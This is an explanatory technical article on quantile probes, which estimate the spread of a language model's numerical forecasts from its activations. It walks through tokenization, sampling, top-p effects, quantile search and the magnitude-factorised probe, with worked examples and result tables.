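# Quantile probes: reading the spread of a language model's numerical predictions from its activations

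## What a quantile probe estimates

A quantile probe is a small neural network that estimates how widely a language model's numerical answers to a question would vary. It uses the values the model computes internally while processing the question, and it replaces the usual procedure of asking the model the same question many times and measuring the spread of its answers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Auto-Regression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) proposed the method and tested it mainly on time series, which are lists of successive measurements whose next value the model has to predict.

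Language models can forecast numbers by writing them as text. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote time series as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them. They found that the language models did this about as well as models built and trained for forecasting, and sometimes better. Such a forecast needs a range as well as a value. In *Prediction Intervals*, a work on ordinary statistical forecasting, Chatfield (1998) describes a sales manager who asks for a single target figure for demand. Too much stock is expensive to hold and too little loses sales, and the manager can't weigh these two risks with only one figure.

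### How a language model writes a number

Before a language model can predict the number that follows "12.1, 12.4, 12.9,", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with, which all come from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build this vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, and *Large Language Models* (2026) puts its size on the order of ten thousand entries. The merging can split numbers into uneven pieces. Gruver and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. Other models split numbers more regularly. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut a long number into chunks of three digits from the left, while Llama 1 and 2 use a separate token for each digit. Digit-by-digit tokenization is the easiest to follow, and Llama-2-7B, the main model in the experiments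 on quantile probes, uses it.

The model then makes a forward pass. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each token's vector using the vectors of that token and the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. At the end, the model uses the last token's vector to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

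So one pass yields probabilities for one token. To get a whole number, software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and it goes on until a comma or some other end mark comes up. This is autoregressive sampling. The probability of a complete number is the product of the probabilities along the way. With invented figures, the chance that the model continues the series with 13.2 might be

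P(1) × P(3 after 1) × P(. after 13) × P(2 after 13.) × P(comma after 13.2)
= 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.18.

The calculation has to include the comma that ends the number. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) points out that without an end mark, the probability of the digits 12 would also include the probability of every number from 120 to 130, from 1200 to 1300, and so on.

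Every number the model could write has such a product, and together these products make up the model's predictive distribution. This distribution is well defined only for fixed decoding settings, since temperature, for instance, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. It can take almost any shape. Gruver and colleagues trained a small digit-by-digit model on only 200 draws from each of several awkward distributions, including lopsided and heavy-tailed ones, and it matched or beat standard methods of density estimation. A mean and a standard deviation would describe such shapes poorly, but quantiles can describe them without assuming a particular shape.

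In principle, one could compute the whole distribution by running the model after every possible beginning of the number, because the model gives probabilities for the second digit only after it has processed a particular first digit. But each further digit can multiply the number of beginnings by ten, so researchers usually draw samples instead.

### Ten answers and their quantiles

Suppose that ten runs on the same three numbers produce 13.4, 12.9, 13.6, 13.1, 14.9, 13.2, 13.1, 12.7, 13.9 and 13.6 (invented, again). In order of size they are

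12.7, 12.9, 13.1, 13.1, 13.2, 13.4, 13.6, 13.6, 13.9, 14.9.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. The 0.5 quantile is the median, here halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 13.3. The 0.25 quantile is 13.1 and the 0.75 quantile is 13.6. The distance between those two is the interquartile range (IQR), here 0.5, which is the width of the middle half of the answers. A 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile and leaves out 5% of the distribution at each end. None of the ten samples falls exactly at those two points, but a common rule for interpolating between neighbouring values puts them at 12.79 and 14.45.

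If the largest answer had been 18.0 instead of 14.9, the median and the IQR would have stayed the same, but the top of the 90% interval would have risen to about 16.2. The ends of a wide interval depend on a few rare answers, and ten runs are too few to estimate them well. Gruver and colleagues suggest drawing about 20 samples for a forecast, and Requeima and colleagues normally drew 50.

A single sampled answer of 13.4 does not show how widely a model's answers vary, because a model whose answers range from 5 to 40 could also produce it. Always taking the most probable token does not show the spread either, because it returns the same number every time. The probability of the answer, which the software can report, is also not enough. If 13.2 has a probability of 0.18, the answers that make up the other 0.82 may all be within half a unit of 13.2, or some may be in the hundreds.

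### One pass, several quantiles

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a larger model's activations. Training adjusts only the probe. Researchers have mostly used probes to sort activations into categories, for example to tell whether a statement the larger model has written is true.

Piskorz and colleagues ask more of a probe. They run the language model once over an input such as "12.1, 12.4, 12.9,", pass the activations to the probe, and take from it several quantiles of the distribution that repeated sampling would have traced out. The language model writes no number. In symbols, let x be the input and let F(y | x) be the total probability that the model gives to numbers no greater than y. The target at level τ is

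Q(τ, x) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ τ,

and the probe is a function of the activations that should come close to Q(τ, x) at each chosen level. If the ten invented answers were typical, a good probe would return roughly 12.8, 13.1, 13.3, 13.6 and 14.5 for the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. Sampling does not disappear altogether. Somebody still has to draw many answers to many inputs in order to train the probe, and any saving comes later, on new inputs.

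This is not guaranteed to work. At the end of the pass, the language model has produced probabilities for the first token only, and a leading 1 fits 1.3, 13 and 130 equally well. The decimal point, which determines the size of the number, comes later in the text. The probe can succeed only if a small network can extract information about digits the model has not yet written from activations computed before the first digit.

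Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first presented the idea in 2025, in a poster of the same title at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop on foundation models for structured data, such as tables and time series. The full paper followed at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, with a more cautious abstract. The workshop abstract says that autoregressive decoding "is ill-suited" to continuous values and that the probes approximate summary statistics with less computation. The conference abstract says that decoding "may be ill-suited" and leaves open whether probes are a workable alternative to sampling that needs less computation.

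The study examined whether a probe could recover the spread of the predictive distribution and three measures of its centre: the mean, the median and the answer produced by always choosing the most probable token. It also examined whether a trained probe would be useful in practice, which depends on how much computation it needs, how accurate it is and how well it handles series unlike those in its training data.

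### Spread, error and doubt about the parameters

A quantile probe estimates the spread of the language model's own answers, which is one of several quantities that researchers call "uncertainty". Neither the definition of Q(τ, x) nor the probe's training uses the true next value of the series. A probe therefore counts as accurate if it reproduces the quantiles of the model's forecasts, even when those forecasts are bad.

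Error against the true value is a separate matter. Say that the next measurement in the example turns out to be 16.0. All ten answers lie below it and the median misses by 2.7, more than five times the IQR. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the general relation between a model's uncertainty and its performance. Suppose that squared error measures the cost of a wrong forecast. The best single guess under the model's distribution is then its mean, m, and the model's uncertainty is the variance of that distribution: the squared error one would expect if reality followed it. If reality instead follows a process with mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of the same guess is

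(m − μ)² + σ².

This expression does not include the model's own variance. The two quantities are guaranteed to agree if the model's distribution matches the process that generates the data, and only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether it does. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model.

Language models sometimes give wrong answers with little variation. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and examined the 5% of cases where a model's own uncertainty scored lowest. Some of those answers were wrong, and on average models disagreed more on the wrong ones than on the right ones. The pool included HotpotQA, whose questions have verbal answers, so for numerical forecasts the result is evidence only by analogy, though there is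 no obvious reason they would differ.

That comparison between models touches on a further quantity, doubt about the parameters. A model's parameters are the values that it acquires in training, and other training data or another random starting point would have led to other values. The question is how much the prediction would change across the plausible alternatives. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) separates this part from the spread under fixed parameters by means of the law of total variance. The paper applies the law to the probabilities of labels; for a numerical answer it reads

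total variance = variance of the mean answer across parameter settings + average variance within a setting.

If two equally plausible models give answers centred on 13.3 and 15.3, each with a variance of 0.25, then the variance of the two means is 1 and the total variance is 1.25. Anyone who samples only the first model will find a variance of 0.25, however many answers they draw, because a frozen model has only one setting of its parameters. A probe trained on those answers will also miss the variance between the models.

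Papers often call the spread within a model "aleatoric" uncertainty and the variation across parameter settings "epistemic". Bickford Smith and colleagues show that researchers have used each word for several different quantities, so it is safer to name the quantity itself.

Requeima and colleagues use "confidence interval" for a range between two quantiles of a model's samples, and so does the work on quantile probes. Chatfield notes that statisticians usually keep the term for estimates of a fixed but unknown parameter, and he prefers "prediction interval" for a range that should contain a future value. Neither term fits a quantile probe's output very well, because the output is a range for what the language model would write. "Prediction interval" also suggests a claim about the true value, which the probe's training does not support. The plain word "interval" avoids both misreadings.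 An interval's coverage is the share of values that fall inside it, so it depends on which values are counted. For example, the interval from 12.79 to 14.45 contains eight of the ten invented answers but misses the true value of 16.0.

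## Measuring the distribution that the probe must match

Piskorz and colleagues sampled from the language model to measure the quantiles used to train the probe. The details of their procedure matter because the probe learns to match the sampled distribution, including any truncation caused by the sampling settings.

### From a series to a hundred answers

The synthetic series in the study are 3 to 40 values long and come from simple functions such as sine waves, with added noise. Each series becomes a line of text with a comma after every value, including the last, so the model's next token starts a new number. The number of decimals depends on the scale of the data, from four for values between roughly −1 and 1 down to one for values in the thousands.

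Piskorz and colleagues left the values at their original scale, whereas Gruver and colleagues had rescaled each series and dropped the decimal point, so that with two decimals 1.23 became 123. The argument against rescaling, which Requeima and colleagues also make, is that the size of a number carries information. For example, a model that has seen many prices written with two decimals may recognise another one. But when Requeima and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on one function, its error, adjusted for the change of scale, rose from 0.065 to 0.084 when the values ran from −1000 to 1000 instead of from 0 to 1. They conclude that rescaling helps when the prompt contains no description of the data. The synthetic series have no description either, so the case for leaving them unscaled is weaker than it would be for real prices or temperatures. Leaving them unscaled does make the test harder,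 because the probe has to handle answers near 0.003 as well as answers near 8,000.

For each series, the researchers drew 100 answers at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and with top-p set to 0.95, which removes unlikely tokens. With Llama-2-7B they allowed only digits, the decimal point and the plus and minus signs. The paper does not explain how a number ends without a comma. If the model gives the comma a probability of 0.95 after 13.2 and the software forbids it, the next token is drawn from the options that shared the remaining 0.05. Unless the software stops at the right number of decimals, the samples will contain digits that the model would not normally have written.

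Even with these restrictions, the model can produce a string that is not a number, such as "13..2". Piskorz and colleagues dropped a series if any of its 100 samples failed this way. If each sample fails with probability f, the chance of keeping the series is (1 − f)^100, which is about 90% for f = 0.001 but only 37% for f = 0.01. In most of the remaining series, therefore, the model almost always writes a valid number.

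The four other models in the study, including Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, have tokenizers that do not separate every digit. For these models, the researchers instead allowed all tokens and kept sampling until they had 100 valid numbers. The two procedures can produce different distributions. Suppose a model starts its answer with 13 or 14 equally often, and writes a word after 13 half of the time. Blocking words leaves the answers split evenly between 13 and 14, but if answers that contain words are discarded, only a third of the remaining answers start with 13. The difference is probably small for prompts that contain only numbers.

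The last filter keeps a series in the dataset for a given scale only if the median, the mean and the most-probable-token answer are all smaller than that scale. The mean makes this filter sensitive to rare answers. At scale 1, if 99 samples are near 0.3 and one is 100, the median is 0.3 but the mean is about 1.3, so the filter excludes the series from that dataset, although it can still enter one with a larger scale. The small-scale datasets therefore contain fewer distributions with extreme tails than the model produces.

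### What top-p removes

Before each draw, top-p sampling sorts the possible tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. It sets all the others to zero and scales up the ones it keeps so that they add up to one. With p = 0.95, each step removes at most 5% of the probability. These losses accumulate over the tokens of a number. After k tokens at least 0.95^k of the original probability is left, so for five tokens, such as the four characters of 13.2 and a comma, the loss is at most

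1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23.

The actual loss is often smaller. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the step removes only the other 1%. The effect on the quantiles also depends on where the removed numbers lie. In the example "12.1, 12.4, 12.9,", the first token was 1 with a probability of 0.98. Since this exceeds 0.95, top-p removes every other first token, and all the samples start with 1. If the lost 2% consisted of numbers above 20 and top-p removed nothing else, the 0.975 quantile of the samples would be only the 0.98 × 0.975 ≈ 0.956 quantile of the original distribution. Removing an unlikely last digit, such as losing 13.7 while keeping 13.6 and 13.8, hardly changes the quantiles.

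Removing answers from both ends makes intervals too narrow for the original distribution. If the first step removes 5% of the answers, half far below the others and half far above, an interval that contains 95% of the remaining answers contains only 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the original distribution.

Requeima and colleagues tried top-p values from 0.5 to 1.0, combined with several temperatures, on three models. The error of the median forecast barely changed. For Llama-2-7B on one function, it stayed between 0.032 and 0.035 in all sixteen combinations. They also report that a top-p of 1.0, which removes nothing, sometimes led to extreme values. The median is therefore a poor guide to whether top-p matters, because it can stay in place while the outer quantiles move. Researchers also choose different top-p values. *JoLT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to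 predict entries in tables, shows 95% intervals for the alcohol content of wines, based on 100 samples at a top-p of 0.9. That setting can remove up to 10% of the probability at each token.

Anyone who samples from the same model without top-p should expect more answers to fall outside the probe's outer quantiles than the quantile levels suggest, though this doesn't make a top-p of 0.95 a wrong choice.

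### How far a hundred samples can be off

Even with fixed settings, another 100 samples would lead to slightly different quantiles. The standard formula for this error follows from counting. Let q be the true quantile at level τ, so that each sample falls below q with probability τ. Over repeated batches of n samples, the share below q has a standard deviation of sqrt(τ(1 − τ)/n). Dividing by the density f(q), the rate at which that share grows as the value increases, turns this into an error in the value itself:

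standard error ≈ sqrt(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and n = 100, the formula gives these results for the seven levels that Piskorz and colleagues used:

| Level | Samples expected beyond the quantile | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.13σ |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 25 | 0.14σ |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 5 | 0.21σ |
| 0.025 and 0.975 | 2.5 | 0.27σ |

The outer quantiles are about twice as uncertain as the median. With 100 samples, the IQR of a normal distribution, 1.35σ, has a standard error of about 0.16σ, or 12%, although errors in the two quartiles tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel. Even a perfect probe's predictions would differ somewhat from the measured IQRs.

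Heavy tails make this much worse because the density at the outer quantiles is so low. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has a central peak like the normal's but far more extreme values. The standard error of its estimated 0.025 quantile is about four times its IQR, compared with a fifth of the IQR for the normal. The formula is only a rough guide here, but it shows that 100 samples can't locate that quantile with any precision. The median has a similar problem when the distribution has two separate clusters. If half the answers are near 13 and half near 18, the density between them is close to zero, and the measured median may fall in either cluster or in the gap.

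Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe's quantiles with the measured ones and found larger errors towards the ends of the distribution. On the data between −1 and 1, the mean absolute difference was 0.05 at the median and about 0.6 at the two outermost levels, twelve times as much. If the distributions were normal, sampling error alone would only double the difference from the median to the outermost levels. Either many of the model's distributions have heavy tails or the probe is less accurate at the ends, and a comparison with 100 samples can't show which.

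The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it from 0.27σ to 0.05σ at the 0.025 quantile of a normal distribution would take almost 2,900 samples per series. The researchers list sampling among their study's limitations and call it "an imperfect and computationally expensive proxy".

### Computing probabilities instead of sampling

The model gives a probability for every token, so the error that comes from random draws is avoidable in principle. Requeima and colleagues call their approach LLM Processes. It divides the number line into bins whose width depends on the number of decimals. With one decimal, the bin from 1.0 up to 1.1 has the probability

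P(1) × P(. after 1) × P(0 after 1.),

and dividing this by the bin's width of 0.1 gives a density.

Calculating the probability of one particular number takes only one forward pass. The software adds the number to the prompt and runs the model on the result. Because the model computes next-token probabilities at every position, the software can read off the probability of each digit, ignoring tokens that can't be part of a number, and multiply these probabilities together. This works well for checking how much probability a forecast gave to the value that occurred. But the whole distribution requires the probability of every number the model might write.

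Even with an end mark to separate 12 from 120 and 1200, the product may be less than the full probability of the range from 12 up to 13, because the model could also write 12.0 or 12.4 before the end mark. Requeima and colleagues acknowledge this and compared their densities with histograms of 1,000 samples at each location. The two looked similar for the functions they show, but they did not measure the difference.

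Shysheya and colleagues considered both approaches for tables. They turn the probabilities of possible answers into a distribution by dividing each one by the total over all possible answers. This is practical for a category such as a car's condition, which has only a few possible values. For numbers, they prefer to sample and discard invalid answers, because the full calculation would take too many calls to the model. A five-digit number has 100,000 possibilities. They use only models with one token per digit, since the probabilities of numbers are otherwise hard to calculate.

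An algorithm called Hierarchy-PDF reduces the work by using the fact that many numbers begin with the same digits. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, developed it to compare a model's predictions with the known rules behind a simulated series. They first rescale each series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, so every value has the same number of digits. Two-digit numbers, which Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, used in a later study, show how it works:

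1. Run the model on a prompt such as "61, 42, 59," and keep only the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9. These give ten coarse bins. The probability of a 6, for example, belongs to all the numbers from 60 to 69.
2. Add a 0 to the prompt and run the model again. The ten new probabilities divide the bin from 0 to 9 into single numbers.
3. Do the same for each of the other first digits.
4. Multiply each second-digit probability by the probability of its first digit. The result is a distribution over all 100 numbers.

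With n digits, the complete calculation takes 10^(n−1) passes for each value, because a pass over the series and the first n − 1 digits also returns the probabilities of those digits. Three digits take 100 passes and five take 10,000. Liu and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. They store the model's intermediate results for the text that all the passes share, so each pass processes only the new digits. They also subdivide only the high-probability bins.

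### Finding a quantile digit by digit

Liu and colleagues concentrate on the bins near the peak because those bins affect their error measure most. Finding a quantile, however, requires further dividing only the bin that contains it, because the calculation uses the total probability below a point, and a coarse bin already gives the correct total for the numbers in it. The papers on LLM Processes and Hierarchy-PDF do not search for individual quantiles this way, but their arithmetic allows it if all numbers have the same width.

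The possible numbers then form a tree, in which each digit leads to ten branches and the branches are in numerical order. To find the quantile at level τ, set r = τ and start at the first digit. Add up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on until the sum reaches r. The digit d at which this happens is the next digit of the quantile. Then replace r by

(r − probability of all digits below d) / (probability of d),

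add d to the prompt, run the model again and repeat.

Suppose the series is again "12.1, 12.4, 12.9," and every answer has two digits, a point and one more digit. The first digit is 0 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.98 and 2 with probability 0.01. To find the 0.95 quantile, we add these probabilities in order. The sum passes 0.95 at the digit 1, where it reaches 0.99, so the quantile's first digit is 1 and the new r is (0.95 − 0.01)/0.98 ≈ 0.959. After the 1, the second digit is 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The first two add up to 0.95, which is below 0.959, so the quantile's second digit is 4 and the new r is (0.959 − 0.95)/0.05 ≈ 0.18. The software adds the point itself because its position is fixed. If the model then gives the last digit 0 a probability of 0.30, which is above 0.18, the 0.95 quantile is 14.0. As a check, the total probability is 0.941 up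 to 13.9 and 0.956 up to 14.0.

For five-digit numbers, the first digit's probabilities come from the pass over the input, which sampling and probing also need. Each quantile then takes four more passes, so seven quantiles take at most 28, and fewer if some begin with the same digits. Drawing 100 five-digit samples takes 400 more passes and leaves sampling error, which the search avoids. The search can also follow the same decoding settings, because the software can apply temperature and top-p to the token probabilities at each step before adding them up. For negative numbers, the software must add the digit probabilities in reverse order, because larger digits after a minus sign mean smaller values.

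The method fails when numbers can have different widths. The branch that begins with 12 then contains 12, 12.5, 120 and 1,200, but not 13 or 99, which lie between 12 and 120. The probability of a branch no longer belongs to one continuous range, and one cannot tell from the first digit how much probability lies below a given value. Finding the total probability of numbers below 100 takes 100 passes, because one needs the probability that the whole-number part ends after each of the 10 possible first digits and each of the 90 two-digit beginnings. The total for numbers below 10,000 takes 10,000 passes.

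One could follow only the most likely beginnings of an answer and stop when little probability is left. If the unexamined beginnings have a total probability of 0.02, the share of answers below any given value is uncertain by at most 0.02. That is usually accurate enough for a median but not for the 0.975 quantile, since the unexamined 2% may include most of the answers above it. The computation required therefore depends on how many unlikely beginnings the model spreads its probability over, which nobody knows before running it.

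Piskorz and colleagues reject token-probability methods as requiring too much computation, because a single distribution takes several successive calls to the model. The argument holds up well for their combined data, in which the model's answers range from thousandths to thousands. It is weaker for their smallest scale, where the series have four decimals and normally one digit before the point. If the software restricts answers to that format, a few dozen passes would give all seven quantiles without sampling error. The study does not compare the probe with this method. The case for a probe is strongest when the size of the next number is unknown.

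## From activations to a number of any size

The next value of a series could be a few thousandths or several thousand, so a probe has to estimate the number's order of magnitude as well as its leading digits. Piskorz and colleagues assign these two tasks to separate parts of the probe, and both parts take the same activations as input. They tested this design on three single statistics (the mean, the median and the greedy answer) before extending it to quantiles. The greedy answer is the number the model produces when it always takes the most probable token.

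### The probe's input

For the earlier series "12.1, 12.4, 12.9," the probe uses only the activations of the last token, the comma after 12.9. This is the only token whose vectors can reflect the whole text.

Piskorz and colleagues take the comma's vectors from layers 25 to 32, each with 4,096 values, and join them end to end, which worked better than using any single layer. The result is one long vector, e, with

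8 × 4,096 = 32,768 values.

This vector goes into a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Each unit multiplies the 32,768 values by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The output layer combines the 512 results. The probe contains two such networks, one for the size of the number and one for its scaled value, each with about 16.8 million weights.

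That is small compared with the language model's seven billion parameters but large compared with the training data. The dataset for values between −1 and 1 has about 18,000 series, and the researchers trained on 80% of them. A network with so many weights can memorise its examples, so they penalised large weights and used early stopping, which ends training once the error on separate validation data stops improving.

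### Why ordinary regression fails

An ordinary regression network has a single output, the predicted number, and training reduces its mean squared error. Suppose the targets include 0.003 and 8,000, and the network misses each by 10%. The squared errors are

0.0003² = 0.00000009 and 800² = 640,000.

The second is about seven trillion times as large as the first. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total, so it improves the predictions for large numbers and does almost nothing to improve those for small ones. Predicting 2 instead of 0.003 would barely increase the total.

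A common remedy is to predict the logarithm of the number, because a 10% error is then penalized equally at every size. This works fairly well for numbers that are already in the text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested this on seven models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. It trained linear probes, which compute only a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the logarithm of a number from the activations at its last token. With Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% of the number's value on synthetic prompts and 19% on scientific papers.

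Logarithms are less convenient for forecasts. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the sign needs separate treatment. On a logarithmic scale, 0.001 and 0.1 are also as far apart as 10 and 1,000, although the first difference hardly matters in a series that moves between −1 and 1. Small errors in the logarithm can also matter. The values Yuchi and colleagues recovered were too noisy to show which of two numbers was larger when they differed by less than about 15%. Piskorz and colleagues report that neither plain squared error nor log-scaling gave stable training on their wide range of targets.

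### A power of ten and a scaled value

Their solution, the magnitude-factorised probe, predicts a number's power of ten and its scaled value separately. They define the order of magnitude of a number y as

m(y) = floor(log10 |y|),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For 12.9 the order is 1, because 12.9 lies between 10¹ and 10². For 9.7 it is 0, for 0.034 it is −2 and for −250 it is 2. Dividing each number by its power of ten leaves the scaled values 1.29, 9.7, 3.4 and −2.5. Apart from the sign, a scaled value is always at least 1 and less than 10. Zero has no order of magnitude, and the paper does not explain what happens when a target is exactly zero.

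The first part of the probe is a classifier. It takes the vector e and gives a probability to each possible order of magnitude, from −3 up to a limit that depends on the dataset, such as 4 for values up to 10,000. Training penalises it for giving a low probability to the correct order.

The second part, the value regressor, takes the same vector plus one more input, a scale s = 10^m. Its output, r, is what the scaled value should be if the number has that order of magnitude. The probe runs the regressor once for every order m and multiplies each output by its scale to get a candidate:

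candidate for order m = r(m) × 10^m.

The extra input lets the regressor adapt its output to the scale. If the number is about 10, r should be close to 10 at a scale of 1 but close to 1 at a scale of 10.

The researchers trained the classifier first, then froze it and trained the regressor to reduce the squared difference between r and the target's scaled value. Because all scaled values are of similar size, an error on 0.003 counts about as much as an error of the same proportion on 8,000. For the three single statistics, training in this order worked better than training both parts together.

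To make a prediction, the probe takes the three most probable orders of magnitude, multiplies each candidate by its probability and adds the results.

### A value near 10

Numbers close to a power of ten are the hardest for the classifier. Suppose the input is "9.6, 9.8, 9.9," and the median of the model's answers is 10.1. A very similar input could have a median of 9.9, which has a different order of magnitude, so the classifier may divide its probability between the two orders. With invented figures, the probe might compute:

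| Order of magnitude | Probability | Regressor's output | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

The prediction is

0.56 × 10.1 + 0.40 × 9.9 + 0.03 × 0.9 ≈ 9.64.

This is a good estimate, even though the classifier was far from certain, because the two main candidates nearly agree. It is slightly too low, partly because the three probabilities add up to only 0.99. The paper's formula does not rescale them to add up to 1, so the effect is the same as giving the missing 0.01 to a candidate of zero. Putting probability on too high an order can cause a larger error. If the classifier had given the 0.03 to order 2, with a candidate of 100, the prediction would have been about 12.6.

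The average is much worse if the regressor does not adapt to the scale. If it returns 1.01 every time, the candidates are 10.1, 1.01 and 0.101, and the prediction is about 6.06. This is between the two main candidates but far from both, and the language model might never write such a number after this series.

The training procedure does not rule this out. For each series, only the regressor's output at the scale the classifier ranks highest counts towards the error, so the regressor has to learn from other series what to return at the remaining scales. The printed formula also divides the target by its true power of ten, even when the classifier has picked the wrong one. If the true median is 10.1 and the classifier ranks order 0 highest, training moves the output at a scale of 1 towards 1.01, although the correct output at that scale is 10.1. Piskorz and colleagues do not discuss such cases,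 and their code may treat them differently. Because the prediction averages three candidates, a badly trained output at one scale can also distort the result for series that the classifier gets right.

The classifier predicts the order of a single number, the median of the language model's answers, and its probabilities reflect only how well it can determine that order. A probability of 0.40 for order 0 therefore does not mean that 40% of the model's answers are below 10.

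### How accurately the probe recovers single statistics

On the combined dataset, which contains series of all four scales, the classifier found the correct order of magnitude in more than 90% of cases for each of the three statistics. The researchers had balanced the data across orders of magnitude, so a probe that always chose the most common order would have done badly. But you can usually guess the order from the series. After 12.1, 12.4 and 12.9, for example, the next number will almost certainly lie between 10 and 100. The paper does not report how often the last value of a series has the right order, so the 90% figure alone does not show how much the activations add.

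The comparison on the data between −1 and 1 is more informative because it includes simple guesses based on the input. The table gives mean squared errors against the language model's own statistics. It also includes a plain network, which has one hidden layer of 512 units and predicts the number directly from the same activations.

| Target | Magnitude-factorised probe | Plain network | Average of the series | Last value of the series | Average of the training data |
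|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Greedy answer | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.273 |

The average of the series is the best of the simple guesses, and the probe's squared error is less than a quarter of the average's for all three targets. After taking square roots, the probe's typical error in the units of the series is about 0.08 for the mean and the median and 0.12 for the greedy answer. Using the average of the series to guess the mean or median gives a typical error of about 0.2. Piskorz and colleagues describe the recovered information as fine-grained, but the numbers have four decimals, and an error of 0.08 means that the probe often gets even the first decimal slightly wrong.

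The errors might be larger on entirely new series. For each scale, the researchers cut 33,600 short series from longer curves of 120 points. They took ten pieces of each of 12 lengths from each curve, so there were only 280 curves. They then divided the pieces at random into training, validation and test data, so many test series must share some values with training series. The researchers do not estimate how much this overlap lowers the test error. Their tests on unseen real-world datasets avoid the overlap, but cover only the quantile probe.

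The magnitude-factorised design reduced the squared error by 41% for the greedy answer, from 0.0255 to 0.0150, by 33% for the mean, and by 42% for the median. A plain network that predicted logarithms did no better than the ordinary one on the mean and median, and its error on the greedy answer was higher, at 0.0400. Piskorz and colleagues conclude more generally that when a probe fails, the information may still be in the activations, and a different probe might extract it.

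Some of the improvement may come from the magnitude-factorised probe's size rather than from separating magnitude and value, because its two networks give it about twice as many weights as the plain one. A plain network of equal size would have been a fairer comparison. But the comparison used the dataset with the narrowest range of magnitudes, where the design should help least. Even the plain network had much smaller errors than the simple guesses, so most of the advantage over those guesses does not depend on the new design.

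### Why the greedy answer is hardest

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer is harder to recover because it is a by-product of writing the number token by token and not an explicit function of the predictive distribution. The distribution does determine the greedy answer, because the probabilities of all complete numbers fix the probability of each next digit. But small changes in those probabilities can change the greedy answer greatly.

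If a model's answers are spread almost evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, their mean and median are close to zero. The greedy answer depends on whether a minus sign or a 0 is more probable as the first token, and then on which digit is most probable after the decimal point. If the probability of a minus sign rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the greedy answer might jump from 0.3 to −0.2, while the mean and the median barely move. A small network trained on squared error to predict the greedy answer will tend to give a value between 0.3 and −0.2, which is wrong in both cases.

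Sampling error can't explain the difference, because it affects the mean and median, which are measured from 100 samples, but not the greedy answer, which involves no random draws. The greedy answer also tends to lie further from the average of the series than the mean and median do, which is part of why it is harder to predict.

The greedy answer was also the hardest target for the other four models, with squared errors from 0.016 to 0.020, compared with 0.007 to 0.009 for the mean. Their medians were harder to predict than Llama-2-7B's, with errors of 0.012 or 0.013. The paper does not explain why. These models use different tokenizers from Llama-2-7B, and the researchers sampled from them with a different procedure.

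### Digits that the model has not yet written

Piskorz and colleagues chose Llama-2-7B as their main model because it writes each digit as a separate token, which makes the test demanding. The number's size cannot be determined from its first digit alone, and larger numbers need more tokens before the decimal point.

Larger tokens make this easier. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama versions have a separate token for every number of one to three digits. The first token of 845.2 is then 845, so the first set of probabilities already contains almost the whole answer. For addition problems with three-digit results, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) trained probes on the activations from which a model writes the first digit. In Gemma and Mistral, which use one token per digit, the probes identified the last digit less than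 24% of the time at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes identified every digit with high accuracy.

The poor results for Gemma and Mistral are compatible with the success of the magnitude-factorised probe, because finding the last digit of a sum requires an exact calculation, while a forecast's approximate size often follows from the preceding values. A typical error of 0.08 also leaves most of the later decimals undetermined.

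Three-digit tokens are of limited help for values between −1 and 1. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's three-digit tokens contain only digits, so 0.3421 becomes 0, a decimal point, 342 and 1. With either kind of tokenizer, the first token is usually a 0 or a minus sign, and the digits that distinguish 0.3 from 0.7 come later. The similar errors for the newer Llama models on this dataset are therefore evidence that the result does not depend on Llama-2's tokenizer.

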